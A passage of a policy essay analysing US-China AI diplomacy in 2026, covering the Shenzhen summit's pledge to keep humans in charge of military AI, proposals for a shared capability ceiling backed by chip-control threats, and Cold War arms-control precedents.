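On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If they do, each country could learn how the other tests for dangerous abilities, though each would still be free to release a model that failed. Later agreements could build on those tests.

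Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. They promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Korea Times had understood the exchange planned for November to be this summit. Reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation but no separate session of experts, so it is unclear whether the dialogue itself met again.

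The best-known result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC in an interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. No written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

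Bessent's own statements leave the scope of the agreement unclear. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later to the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but probably not the other two. The last version would let a general approve an invasion and leave every later decision to machines. Trump said separately that the two countries had agreed on "joint guardrails" and would work on "moderate regulations", but he did not say what these would be.

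This record is weak evidence that China would refuse to limit AI, because neither government is known to have made the other a specific offer. But it shows that both are willing to talk while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union also started modestly, with a hotline in June 1963. They took nine more years to cap their missiles, and Washington and Beijing may have less time than that.

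### Throttling in exchange for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and use the threat to win a deal that binds both countries. Washington could throttle China's progress by cutting off chips and rented computing power and by blocking distillation.

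The logic depends on how China ranks its choices. In this example, higher numbers are better for China.

| What happens | Value to China |
|---|---|
| It races, with access to foreign chips | 4 |
| It joins a slowdown that lets it draw level | 3 |
| It races while the United States throttles it | 2 |
| It joins a slowdown that keeps it second | 1 |

If China can race with foreign chips, it has no reason to sign an agreement. If it expects its access to those chips to be restricted, it would prefer a slowdown that lets it catch up, but it would still refuse one that kept it in second place. It must also believe that the restrictions will end once it signs, or it has no reason to agree.

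Amodei's speed limit would not meet Goldstein and Salib's condition, but a common ceiling might. Suppose China is six months behind, and both countries agree to stop at a level that American companies will reach in six months. If China advanced at the same speed as those companies, it would reach the ceiling and catch up in 12 months. If throttling halved its speed, it would take 24 months, so avoiding the throttle would save China a year.

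Under such a deal, the United States would give up its lead in the most capable models and could no longer use chip controls to hold China below the ceiling. It would keep its much larger stock of chips, so it could run more copies of its models. China would give up the chance to overtake the United States during a pause, and would have to restrain its own companies and let outsiders check that it had done so.

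The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a ceiling of this sort. Its "Plan A", which Gan analyses, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long enough lead to win outright. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, parity would make the agreement more fragile. Aschenbrenner would expect such a short lead to be enough with superintelligence, so the ceiling would have to be low enough that a cheater was still far from reaching it.

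*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) had earlier offered a friendlier proposal, in which both governments would back a single leading laboratory so that neither country had to come second. But each would have to share its best research with its main rival, which is much harder to imagine than a common ceiling.

### Would the threat work?

The threat is strong because China still needs foreign chips. According to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, analysts in Beijing and Shanghai admit in private that the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, though Chinese officials say in public that they do not want them. This dependence may not last. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server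 market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. These figures understate Chinese companies' dependence because they leave out chips rented abroad, but the threat will still weaken as Chinese production grows.

Washington has already carried out part of the threat without asking for a limit on AI in return. It published the November rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Commerce Department credited Bessent's department, the Treasury, with helping to write the rule, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Bessent was involved in both the talks and the restrictions, but he told CNBC that staying ahead in AI and keeping humans in charge of weapons were "two very different" matters. The American trade negotiator had also taken security-related export controls "off the table" in September. The United States could still offer to relax the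 new rule in exchange for limits on AI, but it would first have to put export controls back on the agenda.

Many American specialists oppose that. Carnegie rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington eases controls in return for Chinese promises, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to leave export controls out. Their concern is reasonable, because China could keep the chips even if it later stopped honouring its safety promises. Washington could reduce the risk by releasing chips in stages, as inspectors confirmed each step, or by supplying computing power from data centres that it could switch off. Goldstein and Salib's threat also differs from a simple sale, because the United States could offer to hold back new restrictions without lifting old ones.

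The opposite objection is that pressure makes Beijing less willing to compromise. China answered the first chip controls by restricting exports of metals used in chipmaking. In 2025 its threat to cut off rare earths helped persuade Trump to lower tariffs, so Beijing may expect to win the next confrontation too.

China's response to the November rule was milder. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the following week it extended a pause on its own curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, and a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes a Commerce Ministry researcher who said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options". Xi also had his own reasons to avoid a fight before a party congress in 2027. The episode shows that pressure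 does not always bring immediate retaliation, but it is not evidence that pressure brings concessions on AI, since China made none.

A threat also works badly if it is unclear whether Washington means it. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers two policies, bargaining over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between. That might be the worst outcome for Goldstein and Salib's plan, because Beijing would have little reason to fear throttling or to believe that signing would end it.

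### Negotiating from a larger lead

McGuire thinks the United States should widen its lead before it seeks an agreement. He argues that as long as China is only eight months behind, it will expect to catch up and will not accept real limits. Closing the gaps in export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then see American AI as a profound threat and would accept limits on itself to get even modest limits on the United States. McGuire also expects China to comply, for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

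McGuire sees only two alternatives, loosening the controls in the hope of goodwill or waiting for a disaster, and he rejects both. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led to the hotline and the test ban within a year, but McGuire notes that Chinese leaders have had no such experience. They also draw a different lesson from the Cold War. When a columnist told a Chinese counterpart about the decade of nuclear diplomacy after the crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

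The missile crisis is a poor precedent for bargaining from a large lead. The United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, and neither of the 1963 agreements limited the number of warheads. The Soviet government spent the next decade building up its arsenal and accepted a cap on missiles only when it had caught up. China might respond to a wider American lead in the same way, though a shortage of chips would make catching up harder.

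McGuire's bargain requires the United States to accept limits when it has a large lead and least needs China's consent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which it might do so. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The threat leads the two governments to agree on limits that fall mostly on the United States, and China checks compliance mainly in American data centres.

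McGuire's strongest point is that China has little reason to trade away a race it thinks it can still win. But China did not behave quite as he expected at the Washington summit in September. Its list from the summit did not mention export controls, though Xi had regularly complained about them to Biden. Kyle Chan attributes the omission to China's growing confidence in its own chips. If he is right and Washington waits for a larger lead before negotiating, the controls may give it less to bargain with.

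### Reassuring Beijing first

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, want the United States to negotiate with China before China puts its full industrial strength into AI. They do not ask the United States to stop competing. They argue that China will eventually build very powerful AI whatever Washington does, because it has the skilled researchers and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. They conclude that the United States should use the time it has to agree on guardrails.

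They worry most that Chinese leaders will come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, for example if Washington used it to stir up dissent in China. Beijing might then take the steps against Taiwan and chip production that Werner warned of in 2024, or merge its AI companies into one national champion. It could also build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. This last danger is less urgent because China is short of chips, and a huge data centre is of little use without them.

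To prevent this, Brundage and Werner propose that American leaders make clear that they do not intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese government. The United States could also pay to fix security flaws in free software used worldwide, and make verifiable promises about military AI. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. It helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on underground tests.

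Reassurance is convincing only if the country offering it gives something up. A president who treats AI as a race to win will not calm Beijing by saying he means no harm. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a treaty, and many Western sceptics began to take him seriously. A comparable step in AI would be to hold back the most capable models or to open some American data centres to inspection before China did the same.

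The United States may be able to take a first step of this kind without giving up its lead. According to ChinaTalk, if American companies spent six more months testing each new model before release, their real lead would probably not shrink, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to copy. But to reassure China, the companies would have to slow development as well as release, and let someone verify that they had done so.

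McGuire would object that China would take advantage of such restraint and offer nothing in return. That is possible, so the first step should be small enough to reverse. Brundage and Werner's case is strongest if China is racing out of fear, and McGuire's is strongest if it is racing out of ambition. Goldstein and Salib's plan depends less on China's motive, because it gives an ambitious government a reason to stop and a fearful one a guarantee that it will not fall further behind.

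That guarantee would have to survive changes in American politics. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. By December 2026 Chinese analysts feared that Trump was losing influence to politicians who wanted tighter chip controls. They also expected that if American politicians slowed their own AI companies, they would try to slow China's too. A president's promise not to hold China back would do little to reassure Beijing if Congress could impose the restrictions anyway.
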